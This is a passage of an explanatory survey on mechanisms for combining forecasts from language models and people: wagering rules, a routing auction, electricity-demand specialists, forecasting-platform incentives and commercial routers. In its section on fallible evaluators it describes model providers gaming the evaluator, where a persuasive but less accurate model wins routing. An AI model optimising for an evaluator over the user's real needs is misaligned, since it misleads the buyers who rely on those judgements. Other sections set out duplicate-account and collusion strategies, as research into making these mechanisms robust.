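Suppose two participants with equal stakes forecast 30% and 70%. Their average score is 0.71 whether or not the event happens. Under WALLA I, a newcomer who knows nothing can forecast 50%, which scores 0.75 either way, and make a small but certain profit. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, found this kind of profit, called *arbitrage*, in the classic rule and observed that rewards then don't necessarily go to the best-informed participants.

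WALLA II removes the arbitrage because the others' average forecast is also 50% and scores 0.75. The two baselines differ by 0.04, which is the disagreement term D from the analysis of linear pools.

WALLA II lacks *normality*, the property that a participant never expects to gain when a rival's forecast improves. Suppose a participant believes 50%, one rival says 100% with a stake of $1, and another says 0% with a stake of $2. The rivals' average is 33%. If the first rival improves its forecast to 50%, their average falls to 17%, which the participant considers worse, so the participant's expected advantage rises from 0.03 to 0.11.

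Payouts in both versions can add up to more than zero, so the operator may have to pay the difference. Luo and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the deficit is at most 1/(4c) per question, regardless of how many people participate or how much they stake. With c = ½, that is 50 cents. Raising c to 5 would lower the limit to 5 cents and divide every best stake by ten, which leaves the weights unchanged. But it would cut the reward for an advantage of 0.2 from 2 cents to 0.2 cents, so a smaller outside incentive could outweigh the reward.

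If every other model stakes nothing, the baseline formula divides zero by zero, as SBayes does when every specialist is asleep. Adding a baseline predictor with a small fixed stake would prevent this.

### How well WALLA combined four models

Luo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. Each model had a small stake network, which set a stake based on the model's internal state after the question. Training changed only these networks. A network needs no access to its rivals, because its advantage can be calculated from its own stake and payout.

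The questions came from MedMCQA (medical exams), MMLU (exams in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and PubMedQA (yes-or-no questions about medical research). The networks used for ARC-Challenge had trained only on MMLU. In the PubMedQA test below, one randomly chosen model received the relevant research abstract and another received an irrelevant one.

The table shows accuracy, with calibration error in brackets, both in percentage points. Self-certainty gives more weight to models with more confident forecasts. Stacked generalisation trains one central network on all the models' internal states, so it has more information than any decentralised method.

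| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single model | 79.8 (3.2) | 87.2 (8.7) | 90.4 (7.6) | – |
| Equal average | 76.5 (8.1) | 85.2 (5.1) | 87.4 (7.4) | 74.6 (11.3) |
| Self-certainty | 74.4 (4.6) | 86.6 (1.4) | 89.2 (2.7) | 71.4 (10.9) |
| RouteLLM, a central router | 81.7 (3.6) | 86.9 (2.0) | 90.6 (2.4) | 77.9 (6.0) |
| Stacked generalisation | 82.7 (2.2) | 87.1 (2.0) | 90.4 (2.2) | 84.4 (6.6) |
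| WALLA I | 81.2 (7.6) | 86.8 (3.3) | 89.9 (6.2) | 81.2 (11.9) |
| WALLA I, logarithmic pool | 80.3 (2.1) | 87.4 (2.9) | 90.7 (3.0) | 78.8 (4.1) |
| WALLA I, each model calibrated first | 82.5 (10.6) | 87.7 (8.2) | 89.6 (8.6) | 87.2 (11.9) |

WALLA I was within 1.5 points of stacked generalisation on the three exam sets and about 3 points behind on PubMedQA. WALLA II gave similar results. Both did much better than equal averaging on MedMCQA and PubMedQA, where the models' areas of competence differed most.

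WALLA's probabilities were less reliable than its answers. Calibrating each model before pooling improved accuracy on three of the four sets but raised the pool's calibration error on all three exam sets. This fits the theorem that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. Logarithmic pooling reduced the calibration error on every set but lowered accuracy on the two medical sets.

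The stakes predicted only moderately well which model would score best on a question. They ranked about 62% of model pairs correctly on MedMCQA and 73% on MMLU, compared with 72% and 82% for self-certainty. Weighting models by self-certainty still gave lower accuracy on MedMCQA than weighting them by stakes, because weak but overconfident models got too much weight.

### When the informed model is less confident

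Luo and colleagues built a synthetic forecasting task, BayesX, in which knowing more makes a forecaster less confident. Each event has a prior probability of 10% or 90%, and a warning signal moves the correct probability closer to 50%. They ran 4, 8 or 12 copies of Gemma 2 and showed the signal to one. The table gives the pool's average distance from the correct probability, in percentage points.

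| Method | 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 33.0 | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| Self-certainty | 44.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Stacked generalisation | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| WALLA I | 8.7 | 16.0 | 24.0 |

Self-certainty gave the informed copy the lowest weight on every question, while WALLA always gave it the highest. Even with WALLA, the pool's error nearly tripled as the number of copies grew, because each uninformed copy staked a little and, with eleven of them, those stakes added up.

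This dilution did less harm on PubMedQA, where the pool only had to choose the right answer. With one informed copy of Aloe among eight, WALLA I was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for equal averaging. Aloe alone was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it.

### Why models stake too much

An overconfident model stakes too much because it overestimates its expected score. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to events that happen 70% of the time, and its rivals' average squared error is 0.20. The model calculates an expected squared error of 0.05 and stakes 15 cents, but its actual average error is 0.27, and it loses 2.3 cents per question. If it assigned the correct probability of 70%, its expected error would be slightly higher than its rivals', and it would stake nothing.

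On MedMCQA, Gemma 2 staked an average of 5.9 cents per question and lost 0.93 cents. After Luo and colleagues calibrated its forecasts, it staked 5.1 cents and lost 0.45 cents, which gives owners a reason to calibrate their models. On MMLU, however, the change in Gemma 2's losses was well within the margin of error.

All four models lost money on average on MMLU, by 0.30 to 0.69 cents per question. In theory, a participant that stakes correctly does not lose on average. Much of the loss probably arose because the networks were trained to match the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero on questions where staking would lose money and positive where it would make money. If a model's advantage is +0.3 on half the questions and −0.3 on the other half, and it can't tell them apart, it should stake nothing, but the hindsight stakes average 15 cents. The same bias would make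 uninformed copies stake on BayesX.

A self-interested owner would train a network to maximise its payouts, or withdraw from the pool. The experiments included no such owner and no attempts at manipulation between models. The results therefore show that stakes can carry useful information about competence, but the evidence for truthfulness still comes only from the proofs.

### An auction for each question

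Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, designed EA-RAM for choosing a single model. A correct answer is worth V to the buyer, and the auction has three steps:

1. Each provider reports its chance of success and its cost. Its bid is V × chance − cost, which is the surplus it claims to offer.
2. The provider with the highest positive bid answers the question.
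3. The buyer's evaluator accepts or rejects the answer. The winner receives V if the evaluator accepts it and nothing otherwise, minus the runner-up's bid in either case.

Suppose V = 1, and a provider has a 50% chance of success and a cost of 0.2. Its true surplus is 0.3, and a rival bids 0.4. If the provider is honest, it loses the auction and gets nothing. If it claims a 65% chance, its bid is 0.45 and it wins. It then receives 0.6 if the evaluator accepts its answer and owes 0.4 if not, so its expected payment is 0.1. After subtracting its cost of 0.2, it expects to lose 0.1.

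Overclaiming changes a provider's result only when it wins a question it would otherwise have lost, and the provider then pays more than its surplus. Underclaiming can only make a provider miss a profitable question. So a provider does best by bidding its true surplus.

But the bid doesn't reveal the provider's probability. A provider with a 50% chance and a cost of 0.2 could claim an 80% chance and a cost of 0.5, since both give a bid of 0.3. The auction can therefore choose a model, but users can't treat the reported chances as calibrated forecasts.

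### How EA-RAM performed

The researchers tested EA-RAM on RouterBench, with 11 older models including GPT-4 and Llama 70B. For each model, they trained a small network to predict from the question whether the model would answer correctly. The table shows average quality, as a percentage, over a range of costs. In the last column, each bid also used the model's results on the ten most similar training questions.

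| Questions | Best central router | EA-RAM | EA-RAM with similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 77.5 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 89.6 | 89.7 | 89.9 |

EA-RAM led on all six sets, but by half a point or less on four of them. All bidders in this test bid honestly, so the auction sent each question to the model with the highest predicted surplus. A central router with the same prediction networks could do that too, so the results mainly measure how good those networks were. Real providers might have better private information, which could make the gain larger.

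The auction did reduce the buyer's work. As the pool grew from 3 to 11 models, the buyer's computing time stayed at 2.2 seconds, including training, while the central router's rose from 4.3 to 16.4 seconds. But the buyer has to send each question to every provider, which exposes users' prompts to providers that lose the auction.

### When the evaluator is wrong or beliefs are correlated

Providers gain when the evaluator accepts an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose two models each cost 0.1 to run. A careful model is right 80% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 80% of its answers. A persuasive model is right 60% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of its answers. The persuasive model wins with a bid of 0.8 against 0.7, although the careful model would give an actual surplus of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

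Chen, Xin and colleagues prove a limit on the surplus lost through such errors. If V = 1, and the evaluator and the providers each typically err by enough to turn a 50% chance into 55%, the loss is at most about 0.2 per question. If the two errors are in opposite directions, the limit is about 0.1. But their proof assumes that the evaluator's errors follow the same distribution for every model, so it doesn't cover an evaluator that favours one model's style. They acknowledge that providers may optimise for the evaluator instead of the user's needs.

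In a test on mathematics and coding questions, they gradually replaced the correct evaluations with those of another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. EA-RAM lost less surplus than the central routers at every mixture of the two. In a simulation with five providers, it also stayed close to the best achievable result as the evaluator's errors grew, but only because the providers allowed for those errors in their bids. Providers that ignored the errors did much worse.

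The proof of truthfulness also assumes that a provider wouldn't change its estimate if it learned its rivals' bids. In the earlier example, a rival's high bid might be evidence that the question is easier than the provider had thought. If this raised the provider's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 65%, winning would be worth 0.05, and its honest bid of 0.3 would miss that gain. In general, if rivals' bids can shift a provider's chance by at most δ, it can gain at most Vδ by misreporting.

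### Duplicate identities

Under the classic rule, splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast doesn't change anyone's total payout. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) proves that the version based on squared error is essentially the only one with this property and three other natural properties, such as treating all participants alike.

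*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) extends the property to a market with a paying client, such as a wind farm that wants better power forecasts. Sellers submit forecasts and stakes, and the market combines the forecasts, weighting each by its stake. Every seller gets a payout under the classic rule. Sellers whose forecasts beat the client's own also split the client's payment in proportion to score times stake.

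In their example, a seller with a score of 0.845 stakes 100 and makes a profit of about 468. If the seller splits into two accounts with stakes of 40 and 60, the accounts make about 187 and 281, the same in total. The rival's profit stays at 532.

This guarantee covers only accounts that submit the same forecast and keep the same total stake. Raja and colleagues suggest that the operator may limit each stake, but a seller could get around such a limit by using several accounts. It would have a strong reason to do so, because nearly all the profit in the example comes from the client's payment of about 1,000. If the weaker seller raised its stake to 500 and the payment stayed the same, its profit would rise to about 809, and it would have 83% of the weight despite its worse forecast.

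WALLA's payout rule implies that it doesn't resist duplicate accounts, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that it does. The charge, c × stake², is smaller for many small stakes than for one large stake of the same total. As an illustration, with figures that are not published results, suppose a participant has an advantage of 0.2 over rivals who have staked 50 cents in total. With one account, it stakes 20 cents and expects to gain 2 cents. Splitting that stake over ten accounts raises the expected gain to 2.7 cents. If each of the ten accounts stakes 5.5 cents, the expected gain is 4 cents, and the participant's share of the weight rises from 29% to 52%.

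A participant can even gain by opening a second account that makes a deliberately bad forecast. Suppose Carl knows that a flip will land heads, and the only other participant is a baseline predictor that says 50% with a fixed stake of 10 cents. If Carl forecasts honestly from one account, he stakes 25 cents and gains 3.1 cents. If he opens a second account that stakes 10 cents on a 0% forecast, he lowers the score that his main account has to beat. The main account now does best by staking 62.5 cents. The second account loses money, but Carl's net gain rises to 9.4 cents, while the combined forecast falls from 86% to 82%. Under the classic rule, with the same total stake, the second account would only lower Carl's total payout.

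EA-RAM handles duplicates better, because an extra bid from the winner can only raise the runner-up's bid and so reduce the winner's payment. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows that the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, is the only mechanism that resists fake bidders, is truthful and meets a few other conditions.

### Collusion

EA-RAM is more vulnerable to providers that cooperate. If the best two surpluses are 0.4 and 0.3, the winner expects a profit of 0.1. If the runner-up agrees not to bid and there are no other bidders, the profit rises to 0.4, which the two can share. A company that owns both models could do this without an agreement. The best model still answers the question, but the buyer pays more.

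Collusion can also hide information. Suppose an operator pays two forecasters separately by the same score, and they believe 30% and 70%. Their honest scores add up to 1.42 whatever happens, but if both report 50%, the total is 1.50. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, recount an earlier proof that any group whose members disagree can guarantee itself a gain like this under any strictly proper score. They construct truthful payment rules that make such gains impossible.

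Colluders could still raise their *expected* rewards under one of those rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) gives truthful rules that prevent this as well. It also explains that when experts collude, the operator can no longer tell from their rewards who forecasts best. Neither WALLA nor EA-RAM uses these rules.

### Risk, uncertain outcomes and outside motives

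The proofs for WALLA and EA-RAM assume that participants are indifferent to risk. A cautious participant might stake less than its advantage justifies, or move its forecast towards its rivals' to make its payout steadier. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) proposes paying participants in lottery tickets, with one winner taking all the stakes. Attitudes to risk then don't matter for a fixed stake, as in the contest lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues. But the paper takes the stakes as given, so its proofs don't show how much a cautious specialist would stake.

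They also give a version for outcomes that the operator observes only with errors. This version corrects the scores so that they are right on average, which could help when a fallible evaluator judges the answers. No correction helps if the operator learns nothing about the outcome.

Participants with outside motives are harder to deter. In EA-RAM, the provider that expects to lose 0.1 by overclaiming would still overclaim if winning the customer were worth more than 0.1. In WALLA, the cost of distorting a forecast depends on how much the honest participants stake, and they stake little when they agree. If ten good models all forecast 90%, none of them expects to beat the others, so their best stakes are close to zero. Someone who then stakes 10 cents on a forecast of 10% gets almost all the weight and expects to lose only about 7 cents.

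SBayes would reduce that participant's weight after the event happened, but WALLA sets new weights for each question, so the attacker can repeat the attack for as long as they can pay. The first attack would succeed, though the honest models could stake more once they expected another.

A baseline predictor with a large fixed stake would make the attack more expensive. If the baseline staked $1 on a forecast of 90%, the attacker would also have to stake $1 to bring the combined forecast down to 50%, at an expected cost of $1.14. But an honest specialist with an advantage of 0.2 over that baseline would stake only 20 cents and get 17% of the weight, so its knowledge would barely change the combined forecast.

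## Records from power forecasting, forecasting platforms and commercial routers

The French electricity company EDF must predict how much power its customers will use, and some of its forecasting models work well only at certain times of year. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) tested specialist algorithms on models from Slovakia and France. The specialists were statistical models with no incentive to misreport or withhold forecasts, so the results are evidence about accuracy but not about resistance to manipulation.

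### Specialists for electricity demand

The Slovak test used 35 models, and the researchers didn't know how any of them worked. The models forecast the next day's demand between 11 a.m. and noon, for 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007. The French test used 24 models, which forecast every half-hour of 320 days from September 2007 to August 2008. The French test left out public holidays, the days next to them and the Christmas period.

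In France, EDF's staff knew in advance when each specialist should not forecast. Fifteen specialists were versions of one regression model, including the version EDF used. Twelve of these made no forecasts in summer, because they differed from the main version only in how heating responds to temperature. Eight others were more flexible regressions, which made no forecasts near public holidays because the staff expected them to do badly then. The last specialist based its forecasts on similar days in the past and was used all year.

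The table shows root-mean-square errors. Demand was typically about 700 MW in the Slovak data and 56 GW in the French.

| Forecast | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the awake specialists | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single specialist, in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture, in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weighting | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed Share | 27.8 | 0.623 |

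The last two methods chose their settings using only the data available at the time. Fixed Share's error was 4.8% below that of the best fixed mixture in Slovakia and 8.8% below it in France. (The paper's text also gives 0.696 for the French mixture, which would make the gap in France 10.5%.) These figures slightly overstate Fixed Share's advantage, because the table shows the better of its two versions for each country, and the better version differed between the two.

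The comparison with the best single specialist is less reliable, because a specialist's error covers only the rounds when it was active, while the aggregator's covers all of them. Some good Slovak specialists were inactive on the hardest days, which made them look better than they were. The French specialists were active more often when forecasting was difficult, which made them look worse. Fixed Share's advantage over the best specialist is therefore probably larger than the table's 8.6% in Slovakia and smaller than its 20% in France.

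The combined forecasts in France also had fewer large errors, which matter most to a power company because they can lead to financial penalties or blackouts. EDF needed each day's forecasts at noon for the next 24 hours. Fixed Share did much better than the best fixed mixture until 9 p.m., but slightly worse between 6 a.m. and noon, when its weights were oldest.

The records suggest that it may sometimes be possible to calibrate the forecast for every set of awake specialists, which looked hopeless in the worst case. Thirty-five specialists can form 34 billion awake sets, but only 74 occurred in Slovakia. In France only seven occurred, with an average of about 2,200 half-hours each. When a timetable determines which specialists are awake, there may be enough data to correct each set separately. The Slovak sets averaged only 15 days each. Fitting a separate mixture to each one in hindsight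 would have reduced the error from 29.2 to 24.5, but with so few days, much of that gain could be noise.

### Where practice departed from the proofs

The learning rates that give the best regret bounds worked badly. For the exponential weighting in the table, the best rate in the Slovak test was about 5,000 times the recommended one. In the French test, the recommended rate changed the weights so slowly that the result was almost a plain average. Devaine and colleagues instead ran many learning rates side by side and always used the one with the lowest total loss so far. They have no regret bound for this method, so the algorithms that did best in the table aren't quite the ones the proofs cover.

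The successful version of exponential weighting also rewarded specialists for moving the combined forecast towards the outcome, rather than for their own accuracy. Suppose the combined forecast is 50 GW, two specialists forecast 52 and 60, and demand is 52. The specialist that forecast 60 gets more credit than the one that was exactly right, because demand was above the combined forecast and 60 was further in that direction. This helps an aggregator find a good mixture, and it reduced the French error from 0.724 to 0.640. But it would be a bad rule for self-interested specialists, because anyone who expected the combined forecast to be too low would do best by reporting the highest number allowed.

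The version of Fixed Share for specialists could help against manipulation, because a specialist that falls asleep gives up its weight to those that are awake, whereas under SBayes it keeps its weight. A specialist therefore can't gain weight on easy rounds, sleep, and then use that weight later. An honest specialist also loses its weight when it sleeps, but this evidently did little harm to forecasts of electricity demand, where no specialist covers only very rare events.

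The French data also contained near-copies, since 15 of the 24 specialists were variants of one model. Giving each of the three kinds of model a third of the starting weight reduced the error of ordinary exponential weighting from 0.724 to 0.696, but made almost no difference to the version that rewards specialists for moving the combined forecast in the right direction. Dividing the starting weight this way also limits the influence an owner can gain by registering copies, although nobody had added these variants for that purpose.

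### Later studies of French demand

*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) shows how little the choice of algorithm can matter when every predictor always gives a forecast. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey forecast French electricity demand a day ahead using three weather forecasts, one from Météo-France and two from the European weather centre ECMWF. They made a separate demand forecast from each and combined the three. The table shows root-mean-square errors in megawatts.

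| Forecast | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather forecast | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| Plain average | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights | 1,085 | 961 |
| Weights updated from past errors | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

Météo-France's forecasts were more reliable in hot weather and ECMWF's in cold weather, but weights that took this into account were hardly better than fixed ones. De Vilmarest and colleagues chose fixed weights because they were simple and performed about as well as the alternatives. It is similarly difficult to gain accuracy from real differences between models by using learned routers.

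To forecast probabilities, they averaged the three central forecasts and fitted one new distribution around the result, because averaging the distributions themselves generally spoils calibration. Giving the model a measure of how much the three forecasts differed made it better at predicting extremes. With this measure, its loss on the lowest and highest percentiles was 21% and 17% lower than that of a simpler model that used only Météo-France. Without it, the reductions were 18% and 11%. The forecasts were well calibrated in both cases.

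Weights that keep adapting should matter more when people's habits change suddenly. For this reason, *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) uses online aggregation to forecast French electricity demand during the 2022 energy crisis. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) combines 16 corrections that discount past data at different rates, and tests them on data from 2019 to January 2021. The test uses observed temperatures instead of forecasts, which isolates how well the method adapts but makes the task easier than real forecasting.

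### Human judges who skip questions

People who assess many related events often skip some of them, and their answers may not fit together. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges and two events, A and B:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% | 67.5% |
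| B | 20% | – | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Both A and B | – | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Each judge is *coherent*, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of that judge's answers. The averages are incoherent because they make "both A and B" more likely than B alone, which is impossible. The last column gives coherent values, obtained by the method described next.

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed choosing the coherent probabilities that are closest to what the judges said. If judge i gave event j the probability qᵢⱼ, the method finds the coherent probabilities pⱼ that minimise

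Σ (pⱼ − qᵢⱼ)², summed over the forecasts that the judges actually gave.

A skipped question adds nothing to the sum, so there is no need to count it as a 50:50 answer. If coherent judges all answer every question, the result is the plain average.

The adjustment can't increase the total squared error, and this guarantee doesn't depend on a track record. Coherent sets of probabilities form a convex set, which always contains the true outcomes (coded as 0 or 1). Moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point reduces the distance to every point in the set. In the example, total squared error falls by at least 0.005, whatever the outcomes.

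But the guarantee covers the total, not each event. In an illustrative example, not a published result, a hostile judge replaces Bob and Chris, becomes the only person to assess "both A and B", and says 100%. With the other answers unchanged, the adjusted probability of B rises from 15% to 40%, although the hostile judge never gave a forecast for B. Logical links between questions therefore give a specialist a new way to influence forecasts for events it does not assess.

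Finding the exact answer is NP-hard in general, because even checking whether forecasts are coherent is at least as hard as checking whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The standard method also becomes impractical for large panels, since it needs about 2ⁿ numbers to describe a distribution over n yes-or-no events. Predd and colleagues use the fact that people rarely assess combinations of more than three events. Their algorithm cycles repeatedly through small groups of related forecasts, making each group coherent in turn. It was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on several real data sets, although making every small group coherent doesn't guarantee that the whole set is. The same researchers' later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, reports "competitive forecasting gains" over rival methods on real forecasts.

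*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied the idea to nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 judges. Giving more weight to judges who seemed more credible significantly improved accuracy over the unweighted adjustment and took about as long to compute.

In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, a related survey of more than 19,000 people, Miller, Wang and colleagues found that partisans gave their own candidate higher chances. These biases balanced out, and the group's forecasts beat those of the betting market Intrade. This is good evidence that averaging can cope with sincere bias on both sides, but it provides little evidence about how averaging handles a coordinated group that pushes in one direction.

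Hess and Levine (2024) also use the method with language models. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, they work out the exact boundaries of the coherent set and apply the result to merging experts' forecasts and eliciting a model's beliefs.

### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Public forecasting platforms let forecasters choose which questions to answer, then rank the forecasters by score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus as they worked in 2021.

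An average score rewards people for skipping hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact probability. A total score can instead reward people for answering more questions, even by copying. Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community's median forecast. Copying also makes the community's forecast slow to react to news, because people who copy rarely come back to update. A specialist that copies SBayes, by contrast, gains no weight.

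Forecasters have a reason to withhold useful information, since sharing it helps their rivals. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, and three of them on less than 6%. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better for them not to share. This account is direct evidence of a motive, but the comment rates alone are not, because writing comments takes time and the rates are not compared with those on a platform that rewards sharing.

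Prizes for the top few places also reward distorted forecasts, as expected from the proofs about winner-take-all contests. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions faced 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows.

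The most serious flaw they found was in the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used. It averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. If a question closed early, its few days counted as much as a full year would have. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. Someone who forecasts p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

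0.1 (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) p².

Lower scores are better, and this score is lowest at p = 74%, because the forecast counts in full if the event happens but for only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. Weighting each day as a fraction of the question's planned length fixes this. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, and the score is lowest when the forecaster reports their true estimate of 10%.

Early forecasts on one question, whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, looked too high in the way this rule rewards. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone inflated them deliberately, and a single question can't show that the rule was responsible. Forecasters may learn from a flawed score without noticing the flaw, or those whose habits happen to suit it may rise in the rankings. This matters for aggregation because Good Judgment recruited its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of the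 platform.

Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that the other participants had voted not to change the rule. It also said that the Superforecasters' own platform used a proper scoring rule. The flaw complicates some of the evidence for extremising, which helped Good Judgment's team win that tournament. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the rule sometimes rewards extremising accurate forecasts, but they guess that this had little effect on the results.

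Manipulators can also target the information that forecasters use. In 2017, an unknown group calling itself Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day. The group may have been motivated more by mischief than by money. Proper scoring rules do not protect against this kind of manipulation, because the traders who were fooled could all have been reporting their honest beliefs.

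### Routers that serve their owners

The company that runs a commercial model router may have its own reason to choose models badly, whereas in the cases so far, anyone trying to distort the combined forecast has been a participant or an outsider. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a system that sent most questions to an efficient model and harder ones to a deeper reasoning model. The company pays for the computing, while subscribers pay a fixed fee and mostly want a good answer quickly.

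Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyses this conflict as a game. The company decides which of two models to try first and how often to escalate after a failure. The user then decides whether to keep trying or give up. Here is an illustration with invented figures:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 40% | 90% |
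| Company's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| User's wait per attempt | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Company's average cost per success | 2.5 cents | 3.3 cents |
| User's average wait per success | 25 seconds | 16.7 seconds |

If the answer is valuable enough for the user to keep trying with either model, the company saves money by using the standard one, although the user would prefer the reasoning model. If only the reasoning model is worth the wait, the company may do best by escalating to it just often enough to keep the user from leaving.

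The company may even gain by making its models slower. Suppose an abandoned task costs it an average of 1 cent in lost future subscriptions. If the standard model becomes so slow that users give up after one failure, the company's expected cost falls from 2.5 cents to 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 cents. But only 40% of tasks now succeed, whereas before users kept trying until they did. Mahmood proves that slowing the models down can reduce the company's costs whenever losing a task costs it no more than completing it. The paper suggests that users could respond by cancelling their subscriptions, and that companies could offer guarantees or let users choose the model.

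Mahmood's analysis is theoretical and doesn't show that any company does this. It assumes that the user knows the routing policy and that each attempt has the same chance of success, no matter how many earlier attempts have failed. The second assumption helps explain why escalation is rarely the company's best policy in the game. In practice, a failed attempt is often a sign that the question is too hard for the standard model, which makes escalating more worthwhile.

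Regret bounds don't protect users from the owner, because the owner chooses which loss the algorithm minimises. If that loss is the company's cost per completed task, an algorithm with low regret will learn to pick the standard model in the example. Outside tests can't easily reveal the owner's motive. The commercial routers that Fastino Labs tested were less accurate than random choice at the same cost, but this could happen because a router is poor or because it serves its owner's interests.

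On independent platforms such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models, the model providers can act strategically too. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, study how a provider should set its price to earn the most from the traffic it attracts. Their model, fitted to real OpenRouter traffic, explained about 90% of the variation. Users responded to price, speed and a "perceived value" that includes a model's reputation. Traffic therefore shows which models people chose but not whether those models gave the best answers, and a router that learned from it could favour well-known brands.
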